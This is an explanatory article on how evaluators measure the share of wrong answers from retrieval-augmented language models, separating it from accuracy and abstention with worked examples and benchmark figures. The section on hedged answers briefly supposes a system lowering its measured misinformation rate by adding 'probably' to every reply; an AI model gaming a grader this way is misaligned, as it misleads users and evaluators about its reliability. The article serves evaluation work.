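# Misinformation rates in retrieval-augmented language model answers, and why they are measured separately from accuracy

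## What counts as misinformation in an answer drawn from retrieved documents?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents or records and passes them to a large language model along with the user's question. Organisations use RAG to answer questions from their own files, such as case law, hospital records or staff policies, and chatbots use it when they search the web. A RAG system can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer. Its misinformation rate is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. Evaluators report this rate separately from accuracy, the share that it answers correctly, because a refusal and a wrong answer lower accuracy by the same amount.

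In the evaluation of language models, an answer is misinformation if it is false and the system states it as true, whether the error comes from the model, the search or the documents. The word does not imply an intent to deceive, which is how people often distinguish it from disinformation.

### How a retrieval-augmented system produces an answer

Suppose an employer has loaded its staff handbook into a RAG system, and an employee asks how many weeks of parental leave the handbook grants. The answer in the handbook is 16.

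The model usually receives a few passages rather than the whole handbook. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline built to resemble those in industrial use. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the corpus (the collection of documents the system can search) into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When the employee's question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and retrieves the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. Another language model reranks these chunks by relevance to the question. The highest-ranked chunks, perhaps the page on parental leave, a page on sick pay and a memo about flexible hours, then go to the generator, the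 language model that writes the reply.

In *RAGChecker*, Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) express the core of this process as m = G(R(q, D, k), q), where m is the response, G the generator, R the retriever, q the question, D the documents and k the maximum number of passages retrieved. The documents enter only through R, so a page that the retriever misses has no influence on the response.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford-led study of legal research products, describes retrieval as a move from a "closed-book" to an "open-book" setting. In the closed-book setting, a model can draw only on its parametric knowledge, which is whatever training has stored in its numerical parameters. That knowledge is unlikely to include one employer's handbook. Retrieval adds the handbook page, but the model keeps its parametric knowledge, and the reply may come from either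 source.

### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

A grader (a person or another model) scores a reply by comparing it with a reference answer, which the evaluators treat as correct. If the reply is "16 weeks", it is right, and the employee can plan on it. If the reply is "12 weeks", which is the unpaid entitlement of many employees under US federal law, it is wrong. The employee has little reason to doubt it, so she arranges childcare from the thirteenth week and may go back to work a month early. If the reply is "I could not find this in the handbook", the system has abstained. The employee then needs a few minutes to check the handbook or email the personnel department, but she knows that she does not yet have the answer. LatticeFlow AI, a vendor of evaluation software, gives a similar case in which a system tells a traveller that the deadline for a refund request is 30 days when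 the retrieved document allows 90. A traveller who read that reply on day 45 might never apply.

Some replies are harder to classify. Leung and colleagues asked their system how much a company had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the system replied that the company had raised nothing. This is a claim about the company that the documents didn't support, even though it resembles an honest "not found". In the handbook example, "the handbook grants no parental leave" differs from "I found nothing about parental leave" in the same way. The researchers also record the opposite mistake. When asked which platform a travel firm had introduced, the system replied that this was "not specified", although the source document described an online booking platform. That reply is false about the document, but it counts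 as an abstention because it tells the user nothing false about the firm.

Evaluators need a rule for how much error makes a longer reply wrong. Magesh and colleagues label a response incorrect if it contains any factually inaccurate information, and correct if it is accurate but incomplete. By that rule, "16 weeks, all at full pay" is wrong if the handbook grants full pay for only ten of them, but "16 weeks" alone is right even if it leaves out the notice period. Evaluators also have to decide beforehand how to classify hedged replies. "Probably 12 weeks, but check with personnel" gives the employee the wrong figure without quite asserting it, and Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that graders should not treat "X is likely true" as "X is true".

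### Truth and faithfulness

An answer is faithful if the retrieved documents support it. A faithful answer can still be false, because the documents may be false, and an answer can be true without their support. The table shows the four combinations for the parental-leave question. The lower left cell covers the case where the employer has since raised the leave to 18 weeks and nobody has replaced the old handbook in the corpus.

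| | Supported by the retrieved passages | Not supported by the retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "16 weeks", from the current handbook | "16 weeks", when the search returned only the page on sick pay |
| **False** | "16 weeks", from the outdated handbook | "12 weeks", when the retrieved page gives 16 |

Both cells in the lower row are misinformation if the reference answer comes from the policy in force. The employee who reads "16 weeks" in the outdated case loses two weeks of leave, even though the system reproduced its source correctly. Ru and colleagues score each claim in a response separately and name three of the cells. A true claim without support is "self-knowledge", a false claim that a retrieved passage supports is "noise sensitivity", and a false claim without support is "hallucination".

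True answers that the retrieved documents do not support (the upper right cell) are not misinformation, but evaluators have reason to watch them. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial RAG products on 1,000 factual questions. (All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products.) The corpus did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions, so a system that kept to its documents would have declined to answer them. Over three rounds (54 trials), the product built on Google's Gemini answered 53 times, and 33 of those answers were true. An evaluator counting unsupported answers would therefore record 53 failures, while one counting false answers would record 20. The questions concerned public facts, which a model can often supply from its training. Training covers much less of what is in a private handbook, so fewer of the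 unsupported answers about one would probably be true.

Magesh and colleagues report a real counterpart to the outdated handbook. When asked about a point of US abortion law, the product Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It linked its answer to a genuine later case that described the old standard and that no court had overturned. A lawyer who followed the link would have found the claim confirmed. The researchers consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

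Studies define "support" differently. Ru and colleagues mean support in the passages that the generator received, while do Rosario and colleagues mean support anywhere in the knowledge base. Magesh and colleagues require a valid reference to the law in force, which they note is stricter than the usual sense in computer science, where agreement with the supplied documents is enough. The *Casey* answer was faithful in the usual sense but failed their test.

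### Whether the reference answer comes from the corpus or from the world

The lower left cell counts as misinformation only because truth in the table means agreement with the real world, not with the documents. Evaluators often write questions and reference answers from the documents in the corpus. If they used the outdated handbook, the reference answer would be 16 weeks, so a reply of "16 weeks" would pass and "18 weeks" would count as an error, even though the employee will actually get 18 weeks.

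Published benchmarks disagree on whether an answer that repeats a false claim from a document is wrong. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) changed facts in source documents and checked whether models repeated the changes. The correct answer to one question, about the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for a particular use, was 30 mg. When the researchers changed the document to read 45 mg, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 45, and they marked it wrong. In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) apply the opposite rule in the part of their test that uses counterfactual documents. *aiXamine* (2025), a testing platform that includes FaithEval, gives the example of a passage stating that wood is magnetic; a model passes if its answer agrees with the passage. According to *HalluLens* (2025), models often relied on common knowledge in this part of the test. They lost marks for doing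 so, so an error rate from FaithEval can include true answers.

It can be reasonable to judge an answer against the retrieved document or against the facts, depending on what the user wants. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) gave models the same questions and documents under two instructions. In "strict" mode, the model had to answer from the document alone, which is what someone asking about the terms of a contract might want. In "truth" mode, it had to treat the document as possibly misleading and give the factually correct answer. When the document contradicted the facts, an answer that was correct in one mode was wrong in the other.

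Liu and colleagues conclude that nobody can call an output false without first specifying a reference world and a rule for conflicts between sources. In one of their examples, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address contradicts the passage but is correct. Their worked example for RAG assumes that the retrieved documents are correct and lets them override the model's parametric knowledge. Under those assumptions, an answer that repeats an error from an outdated handbook would not count as false.

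That standard is too lenient for the parental-leave case. The employee wants to know when she has to return to work, and only the policy in force determines that. A test whose reference answers come from the handbook measures how reliably the system relays the handbook. This is useful, and the two standards will nearly always agree for a well-maintained corpus, but the test cannot detect an outdated page.

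### Other names for the rate, and other uses of "misinformation"

Reports on language models also call the rate of wrong answers a hallucination rate, a confabulation rate or simply an error rate. "Confabulation" comes from psychiatry, where it means false memories that a patient produces without intending to deceive. "Hallucination" is the most common of these terms, and its meaning has changed the most. Liu and colleagues trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. In work on summarisation, it came to cover any statement that the source did not support, even a true one. Many later studies instead use it for fluent statements that are factually wrong.

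Current definitions differ enough to change a count. For do Rosario and colleagues, a "factual hallucination" is a wrong answer, which matches misinformation exactly. Magesh and colleagues also include correct answers that cite a source which does not support them, such as "16 weeks" with a reference to the page on sick pay. LatticeFlow AI's *RAG Hallucination* follows Ru and colleagues and counts only claims that are both unsupported and incorrect, so "16 weeks" from the outdated handbook would be left out. It also reports a share of claims, whereas a misinformation rate is a share of questions. Magesh and colleagues found vendors using "hallucination" loosely. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to reserve it for invented cases, statutes and regulations. By that definition, "12 weeks" with a link to the real handbook would not be a hallucination.

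Some benchmarks use the word "misinformation" for tests that involve no retrieval. One is the misinformation module of Phare, a set of tests from the company Giskard. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) built part of the module from satirical websites and misleading forum posts. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins the elections, and a model fails if it accepts the premise and names a country. Giskard scores resistance to misinformation, so higher is better. In a table of models from around early 2025, the top misinformation score is 89.52%, which could be mistaken for a rate of false answers.

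In other work, the misinformation is in the documents. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, replaced one, two or all three of the passages for a question with plausible falsehoods and recorded how often models abandoned answers they had got right without retrieval. *Worse than Zero-shot?* introduces a fact-checking benchmark with a corpus drawn from Reddit discussions, which naturally contain misleading material.

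The "misleading rate" in *RAG-Stress* (2026) is narrower than a misinformation rate, despite the similar name. It counts only replies that adopt a false answer planted in the evidence, as a share of the questions that the model answers correctly without any documents. The parental-leave question would probably be excluded, since a model without the handbook could answer it correctly only by luck.

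## How is a misinformation rate calculated?

A grader first labels every reply as right, wrong or an abstention. The misinformation rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions asked. Many published error rates divide the same number of wrong answers by a smaller total, which can turn 10% into 25%. The misinformation rate also depends on whether evaluators count whole answers or individual claims, and on how they label replies that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

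### Four rates from three counts

Suppose an evaluator asks a system N questions, and the grader counts C right answers, W wrong answers and U abstentions, so that C + W + U = N. The table gives four rates that evaluators calculate from these counts. Its last column shows each rate for a test of 1,000 questions about the staff handbook, with 600 right answers, 100 wrong answers and 300 abstentions.

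| Rate | Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C/N | How often a question gets a right answer | 60% |
| Misinformation rate | W/N | How often a question gets a wrong answer | 10% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | W/(C+W) | How often an answer is wrong, once the system has given one | 14.3% |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | W/(N−C) | How often the system answers wrongly instead of abstaining, when it does not answer correctly | 25% |

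An employer deciding whether to offer the system to staff needs the misinformation rate. If staff ask 1,000 similar questions in a month, about 100 will get a false answer. An employee who has just received an answer knows that the system did not abstain, so the error rate among attempted answers applies to her. Roughly one in seven of those answers is wrong. The wrong share of non-correct responses mainly interests developers who want to know whether a system abstains when it should. In the example, the system gave a wrong answer to 100 of the 400 questions it did not answer correctly.

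The wrong share of non-correct responses can rise even when users get no more false answers. Suppose a better search step turns 200 of the 300 abstentions into right answers, so the system now gives 800 right answers, 100 wrong answers and 100 abstentions. Its misinformation rate is still 10%, and its error rate among attempted answers has fallen to 11.1%. But the wrong share of non-correct responses has doubled to 50%, because the same 100 wrong answers are now out of 200 non-correct responses instead of 400.

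The error rate among attempted answers can be misleading for a system that rarely answers. If a system attempts 50 of the 1,000 questions and gets 10 wrong, the rate is 20%, although only 1% of all questions got a false answer.

Either of these rates can be converted into the misinformation rate, given one more figure:

W/N = W/(C+W) × (C+W)/N = W/(N−C) × (1 − C/N)

In the handbook example, the misinformation rate is 14.3% × 70%, where 70% is the share of questions attempted, or 25% × 40%, where 40% is the share not answered correctly. Both come to 10%. If a vendor publishes an error rate among attempted answers but not the share of questions attempted, readers can't work out how often users get false answers.

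### The "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience

The choice of formula matters a great deal in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It tests what models recall without retrieval, so its results do not measure how RAG systems perform. For the benchmark, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from tax to software engineering, without giving them documents or tools. They told each model in the prompt that admitting it did not know was better than giving a wrong answer.

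A grading model then sorted the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of replies that are not fully correct. This is W/(N−C), except that N−C now also includes partially correct answers.

The headline figure is an index that Artificial Analysis now calls the Net Score. It is 100 × (C−W)/N, so it runs from −100 to 100, and the handbook system would score 50. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, though other penalties are possible. The index alone is not enough to calculate the misinformation rate, because a model that gets 50% right and none wrong scores the same as one that gets 75% right and 25% wrong. If accuracy is also reported, subtracting the index from it, with both in percentage points, gives the misinformation rate.

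In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced v1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions and whose scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, 68%, and a Net Score of 46, so the model answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up roughly 70% of the questions it did not get right, and this is the benchmark's hallucination rate. The accuracy and hallucination rate add up to more than 100% because accuracy is a share of all questions, while the hallucination rate is a share of only those the model did not get right.

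Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest Net Score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply an accuracy of about 59% and a misinformation rate of just under 5%. Carbon gave about a fifth as many false answers as Fable 5.1, but its accuracy was nine points lower. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its misinformation rate cannot be higher than 4%, because N is never smaller than N−C. But Argon is not among the top three by Net Score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

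The table compares all the rates on the original 6,000 questions. It combines the 2025 figures that Jackson and colleagues give for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, with those that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September for two much stronger models. The two middle columns are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates, and partially correct answers are not counted as attempts.

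| Model | Accuracy | Misinformation rate | Error rate among attempted answers | AA-Omniscience "hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 25% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 26% | 73% |

Haiku and Fable 5 gave false answers to the same share of questions, but only the misinformation rate shows this. Haiku looks far more reliable than Fable 5 by the benchmark's hallucination rate, because it abstained on most of the many questions it could not answer. It looks far less reliable by the error rate among attempted answers, because more than half of its answers were false.

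From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the hallucination rate rose by nine points, but the misinformation rate rose by less than two, from 22.0% to 23.8%. Accuracy rose as much as the misinformation rate did, so the index stayed at about 43. Artificial Analysis attributes the increase in the hallucination rate to the newer model having attempted a larger share of the questions.

Jackson and colleagues describe their hallucination rate as the likelihood of an incorrect answer when the model does not know the right one. W/(N−C) only approximates this likelihood, because some wrong answers come from false information that the model learned in training, with nothing to indicate that it was false. The approximation would be worse for a RAG system. If the handbook in the corpus is out of date, a system that answers "16 weeks" has retrieved a document that supports its answer, but the formula would still count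 this as a failure to admit ignorance.

### Counting answers or counting claims

All the rates so far treat each answer as one unit, which works well when the answer is a number or a name, but RAG systems often write several sentences. Suppose the employee asks for an overview of parental leave and the system replies that the leave lasts 16 weeks, both parents qualify, she must give eight weeks' notice, the leave can begin before the birth, and all of it is at full pay. The first four claims are true, but the last is false because the handbook grants full pay for only ten weeks. Only 20% of the claims are false, yet the whole reply counts as wrong under Magesh and colleagues' rule that any inaccuracy makes a response incorrect.

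In RAGChecker, a framework by Ru and colleagues, a language model first splits the system's response and the reference answer into claims, which are short statements that can each be true or false. A checker then decides whether the reference answer entails each claim in the response, meaning that the claim must be true if the reference answer is. Precision is the share of the response's claims that pass, so it is 80% if four out of five do. Recall comes from the same comparison in the other direction and is the share of the reference answer's claims that appear in the response. If the response includes four of the reference answer's six claims, recall is 67%.

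Finally, the checker compares the claims with the retrieved passages to distinguish noise sensitivity from hallucination, and the two need different fixes. If an old memo in the corpus promises full pay for all 16 weeks, the employer should remove the memo. If no passage contains that promise, the generator is at fault.

One minus precision is close to a misinformation rate for claims, but it tends to be too high because even a true claim fails if the reference answer does not entail it. If the response adds that the leave also covers adoption, and the reference answer omits this, the addition counts against the system. The method therefore needs nearly complete reference answers, which take much more work to write than a short answer like "16 weeks".

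The share of claims that are false doesn't determine the share of answers that contain a false claim. If 100 answers make five claims each and 100 of the 500 claims are false, the claim-level rate is 20%. The answer-level rate is 100% if every answer contains one false claim, but only 20% if the false claims are all in the same 20 answers. Longer answers widen the gap between the two rates. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of being false, 23% of five-claim answers and 64% of twenty-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Real errors tend to cluster, since one misread passage can make several claims false, so the actual answer-level rates would usually be lower.

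The rate also depends on how claims are averaged. Suppose one answer consists of a single false claim and another of nine true ones. Pooling the claims gives an error rate of 10%, while calculating a rate for each answer and taking the mean gives 50%. Pooling also allows a system to lower its rate, without helping anyone, by surrounding a wrong figure with obvious truths about the handbook. A claim-level rate excludes abstentions, because a reply such as "I could not find this" contains no claim about parental leave. The rate is therefore comparable to the error rate among attempted answers, not to W/N.

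Counting claims is better for finding out what is wrong with a system that writes long reports, but counting answers is more useful for telling users how often they will be misled. People act on answers, and one false sentence about pay can upset a family's budget even if the rest of the answer is true. Artificial Analysis runs two document-based tests that score the whole response. In a test of legal work, a document that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. In a test on long medical records, an answer passes only if at least two of three judges find that it is complete and that no claim in it contradicts the record.

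### How to label borderline replies

Some replies do not fit neatly into right, wrong or abstained, whichever unit evaluators count. The table proposes labels for the most common cases, with the handbook that grants 16 weeks as the example.

| Case | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Partly right | "Between three and four months" | Partly right, and not wrong |
| Hedged | "Probably 12 weeks, but check with personnel" | Wrong |
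| Admits ignorance but names candidates | "I don't know, but it could be 12 or 16 weeks" | Abstention |
| Right once, now outdated | "16 weeks", after the employer has raised it to 18 | Wrong |
| Wrong detail beside a right answer | "16 weeks, all at full pay" | Wrong |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean leave for a birth or an adoption?" | Abstention |
| False premise accepted | "Yes, you can take all 20 weeks at once", to a user who assumed that the leave was 20 weeks | Wrong |
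| "The documents do not say", when they do | "The handbook does not give the length of the leave" | Abstention |

An answer that is true but too vague or incomplete should count in N but not in W, because it tells the user nothing false. Jackson and colleagues put such answers in a separate "partially correct" category. For example, a reply of "25" is partially correct when the reference answer for the heating value of a type of coal coke is 24.8. The boundaries of this category can be hard to draw. Under the instructions for their grading model, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million, because it is more detailed than necessary. Counting partially correct replies as wrong would raise Claude Fable 5.1's September misinformation rate from 23.8% to 26.2%, since the figures imply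 that about 2.4% of its replies were partially correct. A vague or incomplete answer does belong in W if the omission creates a false belief. If only employees with a year's service qualify for leave, "yes, you can take 16 weeks" is wrong for someone who has said that she started last month.

**Hedged answers.** The label for a hedged reply depends on whether the system has put forward a single answer. In AA-Omniscience, a reply counts as not attempted if it states that the model does not know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers, even though one is right. "Probably 12 weeks" is different because it gives the employee a single figure to plan with. Liu and colleagues reasonably object to treating a claim stated as likely as a flat assertion, and evaluators can address this by reporting hedged errors as a separate part of W. Any rule must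 treat right and wrong answers alike. If "probably 16 weeks" earned full credit while "probably 12 weeks" counted as an abstention, a system could reduce its misinformation rate to zero by adding "probably" to every reply.

**Outdated answers.** The right answer depends on the policy in force, so every reference answer needs the date someone last checked it. Test designers can avoid part of the problem by specifying the period in the question. Jackson and colleagues include details such as software version numbers. They also changed a question about which case had addressed a point of contract law to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. If the system dates its own answer, as in "the 2024 handbook grants 16 weeks", the statement is true but may not tell the employee what they want to know, so "partly right" is the fairest label.

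**Wrong details.** The strict rule of Magesh and colleagues spares graders from judging how much an error matters, but it treats a wrong page number like a wrong entitlement. The legal test that Artificial Analysis runs penalises only material hallucinations, which is closer to what users care about but requires more judgement from graders. A reasonable compromise is to count an answer as wrong if the false detail could change what the user does, and to record smaller errors at the level of claims. Saying that full pay lasts 16 weeks instead of ten clearly meets that test. AA-Omniscience largely avoids the issue by asking models for the answer without an explanation, but few users would want a RAG system to reply that way.

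AA-Omniscience counts a request for more context as not attempted, which is sensible for a test with one question and one reply but harsh when the question is ambiguous. If an employee asks about leave and the handbook grants different amounts for birth and adoption, the best response is to ask which one the employee means, and the reference answer should list that as correct. In a test that allows a conversation, the grader can supply the missing detail and label the answer that follows.

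A reply is wrong if it repeats or depends on a false assumption in the question, as the reply about 20 weeks does. Giskard's tests apply a similar rule to questions that contain a false claim about politics. The right answer corrects the assumption by saying that the leave is 16 weeks. A reply that says only that employees may take their leave in one block is harder to grade. It is true, but it leaves the employee expecting four extra weeks, so it is partly right at best. Evaluators who deliberately write such questions should decide in advance whether a reply that doesn't correct the premise counts as wrong.

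If a system misses the answer in a handbook and replies "The handbook does not give the length of the leave," the reply is an abstention for the same reason as the "not specified" reply about the travel firm. The label changes if the question is about the document itself. If a lawyer asks whether a contract contains an arbitration clause, and the system misses the clause and says there isn't one, the answer is wrong.

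Abstaining is still a failure when the corpus contains the answer, so it helps to divide the abstentions in U by whether it did. If the handbook covers 120 of the 300 questions on which the example system abstained, the misinformation rate is still 10%. But the employer now knows that better retrieval or a better generator could answer up to 120 more questions, and that the system was right to decline the other 180.

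## Why does accuracy not reveal the misinformation rate?

A system with 60% accuracy fails to answer 40% of questions correctly. Each failure is either a wrong answer or an abstention, and accuracy doesn't show how many there are of each, so the misinformation rate could be anything from 0 to 40%.

Let a be the accuracy, m the misinformation rate and u the share of questions on which the system abstains. Every reply falls into one of these three groups, so

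a + m + u = 1, and therefore m = 1 − a − u.

Accuracy (a), the misinformation rate (m) and the abstention rate (u) sum to 1, so a reader who knows a still needs either m or u to work out the other. If evaluators count partly right replies separately, there are four shares and the reader needs three of them. Because u cannot be negative, m is at most 1 − a, and it equals 1 − a only if the system never abstains. Accuracy does determine the error rate in an exam where candidates must answer every question, but a RAG system can decline to answer.

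If an upgrade to a system reduces abstentions by more than it raises accuracy, the misinformation rate rises by the difference. For example, an upgrade that raises accuracy by 10 percentage points and reduces abstentions by 25 also raises the misinformation rate by 15.

### How CRAG separates wrong answers from missing ones

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) built this distinction into a benchmark for RAG systems. The benchmark has 4,409 questions about finance, sport, music, films and general knowledge. Some ask for a single fact, such as a date of birth, while others require the system to combine several facts or notice a false premise. One asks for the name of Taylor Swift's rap album, which does not exist. About 10% of the questions have answers that change within seconds, such as current share prices.

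For each question, the researchers saved up to 50 web pages from a real search engine. They also built mock databases covering 2.6 million people, companies, songs and other entities, which a system can query through 38 functions. Every system can work from the same evidence, as it stood at the time of the question. As in practice, the evidence is incomplete. The researchers estimate that the 50 pages contain the answer to 85% of the questions, and the top five pages to only 69%. These gaps allow evaluators to test whether a system admits that it does not know.

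Human graders give each reply one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Correct, with no false content | 1 |
| Acceptable | Useful, with at most minor errors that do not harm its usefulness | 0.5 |
| Missing | "I don't know", an empty reply or a request for clarification | 0 |
| Incorrect | Wrong or irrelevant | −1 |

Automatic grading merges "perfect" and "acceptable" into "accurate", which scores 1. The average score is then accuracy minus the share of incorrect replies. The benchmark calls this share the hallucination rate. It is a share of all questions, unlike the rate of the same name in AA-Omniscience. It is close to a misinformation rate as defined here, although it also counts irrelevant replies and leaves out small errors.

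### What retrieval did to the two rates

Yang and colleagues first gave language models only the questions and told them to reply "I don't know" if they were uncertain. They then added retrieved material in three settings. The table shows the results for the two best models on 1,335 of the questions.

| Model and material | Accuracy | Misinformation rate | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no retrieval | 33.5% | 13.5% | 53.0% |
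| GPT-4 Turbo, five web pages | 35.9% | 28.2% | 35.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five web pages and databases | 41.3% | 25.1% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 50 web pages and databases | 43.6% | 30.1% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, no retrieval | 32.3% | 28.9% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, five web pages | 35.6% | 31.1% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, five web pages and databases | 37.5% | 29.2% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, 50 web pages and databases | 40.6% | 31.6% | 27.8% |

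Without retrieval, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo were almost equally accurate, but Llama 3 gave more than twice as many wrong answers because GPT-4 Turbo abstained on more of the questions it could not answer.

Retrieval helped GPT-4 Turbo in every setting if judged by accuracy alone. But with five web pages, its accuracy rose by only 2.4 points while its misinformation rate rose by 14.7, or about six extra wrong answers for each extra right one. With the most retrieved material, its accuracy was 10 points higher than without retrieval, but its misinformation rate had more than doubled. Yang and colleagues attribute the additional errors to irrelevant search results. An older model, Llama 2 70B, changed even more, with its accuracy rising from 22% to 32% and its misinformation rate from 29% to 66%.

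The researchers also put the questions to five commercial systems, which used their own search tools, and had people grade the replies. Accuracy, which counted both perfect and acceptable replies, was 74% for Microsoft's Copilot Pro and 73% for ChatGPT Plus, but their misinformation rates were 18% and 25%. Meta's own system had the lowest accuracy of the five, 62%, and also the lowest misinformation rate, 16%, so ranking the systems by accuracy alone would have put the one with the fewest false answers last. These products have changed considerably since 2024, so the figures don't show how the companies' current systems perform.

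### A more accurate system that misinformed more often

*KERAG* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap. It uses the CRAG questions that come from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between entities, such as a film and its director. One system tested was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which had access to the database functions but had to plan its own queries. Badly planned queries often missed the relevant facts. The system answered 36.2% of the questions correctly and 4.7% wrongly, and it abstained on the rest.

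The researchers' own system, KERAG, retrieves more broadly. It identifies the entity the question is about, collects nearly everything linked to it, filters out what is clearly irrelevant and has a language model reason over the rest. KERAG answered 73.2% of the questions correctly and 20.2% wrongly. It was twice as accurate as GPT-4o with tools, but its misinformation rate was more than four times as high.

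For every 1,000 questions, a user who switched from GPT-4o to KERAG would get 370 more right answers and 155 more wrong ones. Both increases came from questions on which GPT-4o had abstained. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, but readers could not have weighed that harm against the benefit if the paper had reported only accuracy.

A system can be more accurate without producing more misinformation, as later results on CRAG show. *CacheRAG* (2026) describes a system that saves database queries that worked and uses them as examples for planning new ones. If the first query returns too little, the system searches more widely. The table compares it with two versions of KERAG built on different language models.

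| System | Accuracy | Misinformation rate | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with tools | 36.2% | 4.7% | 59.2% |
| KERAG with Llama 3.1 70B | 73.2% | 20.2% | 6.6% |
| KERAG with DeepSeek-V3 | 75.6% | 10.9% | 13.5% |
| CacheRAG with DeepSeek-V3 | 82.4% | 11.2% | 6.4% |

The size of an accuracy gain does not show how much the misinformation rate changed. Replacing KERAG's language model with DeepSeek-V3 raised its accuracy by only 2.4 points but nearly halved its misinformation rate. CacheRAG was 9 points more accurate than the original KERAG, and its misinformation rate was 9 points lower. Compared with the DeepSeek-V3 version, CacheRAG was almost 7 points more accurate but had practically the same misinformation rate.

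Small differences between the two papers' results are not very informative. The papers report the same results for GPT-4o without tools, which suggests they used the same questions, but their accuracy figures for an older competitor differ by 4 points. The underlying models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are probably higher than those of current models given the same material.

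Versions of a single model can also have similar accuracy but very different misinformation rates. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small models in several ways and tested them on CRAG with retrieval. Five of their eight versions of Qwen2.5-7B had accuracies between 47% and 50%, but their misinformation rates ranged from 17% to 51%. The version at 51% had learned to imitate reference answers and never abstained, so its misinformation rate was 1 − a, the highest possible for its accuracy a.

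Llama 3.1 8B was trained with two reward schemes. One penalised abstentions as heavily as wrong answers, and produced a model that was right on 60.3% of questions and wrong on 39.5%, nearly the highest possible rate of wrong answers at that accuracy. The other penalised only wrong answers, and produced a model that was right on 56.6% of questions and wrong on 19.4%. Choosing the more accurate model would mean accepting about twice as many wrong answers for a gain of 3.7 percentage points in accuracy.

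### Similar misinformation rates with very different accuracy

The study of legal research products by Magesh and colleagues is the converse case. The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not choose questions on which a product was known to fail. Of these, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses, 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

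Between March and May 2024, the team typed each question into three products and graded the replies by hand. Another grader, who saw only the written criteria, labelled a sample of 48 replies and agreed with the original label on 85% of them.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |
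| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |

Accuracy does not reveal the misinformation rate because an answer that isn't accurate may be incomplete rather than misleading. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each gave misleading answers to about 17% of questions, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and Ask Practical Law AI only 20%. Magesh and colleagues attribute Ask Practical Law AI's many incomplete answers to its smaller corpus, which contained only articles by its publisher's in-house lawyers, while Lexis+ AI could search cases and statutes.

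Westlaw's product was also more accurate than Ask Practical Law AI, but it misled users about twice as often. This may be partly because its answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, so each contained more statements that could be false.

A lawyer would have more reason to trust an answer from Lexis+ AI than one from Ask Practical Law AI, even though their misinformation rates were similar. Excluding incomplete replies, about a fifth of the answers from Lexis+ AI were hallucinated, compared with almost half of those from Ask Practical Law AI.

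The study's categories only roughly correspond to right, wrong and abstained. "Hallucinated" includes true answers whose cited source does not support them, and "incomplete" includes correct answers without citations. Some of the 62% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers rated incomplete may therefore be correct, which would narrow the gap in plain accuracy. LexisNexis also released a new version of its product after the test.

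### Does accuracy suffice once it is high?

Most of the systems described so far answered fewer than 80% of questions correctly. The distinction between accuracy and misinformation rate may matter less as systems improve. The misinformation rate cannot exceed 1 minus the accuracy, so a system with 98% accuracy has a misinformation rate of at most 2%, however often it abstains.

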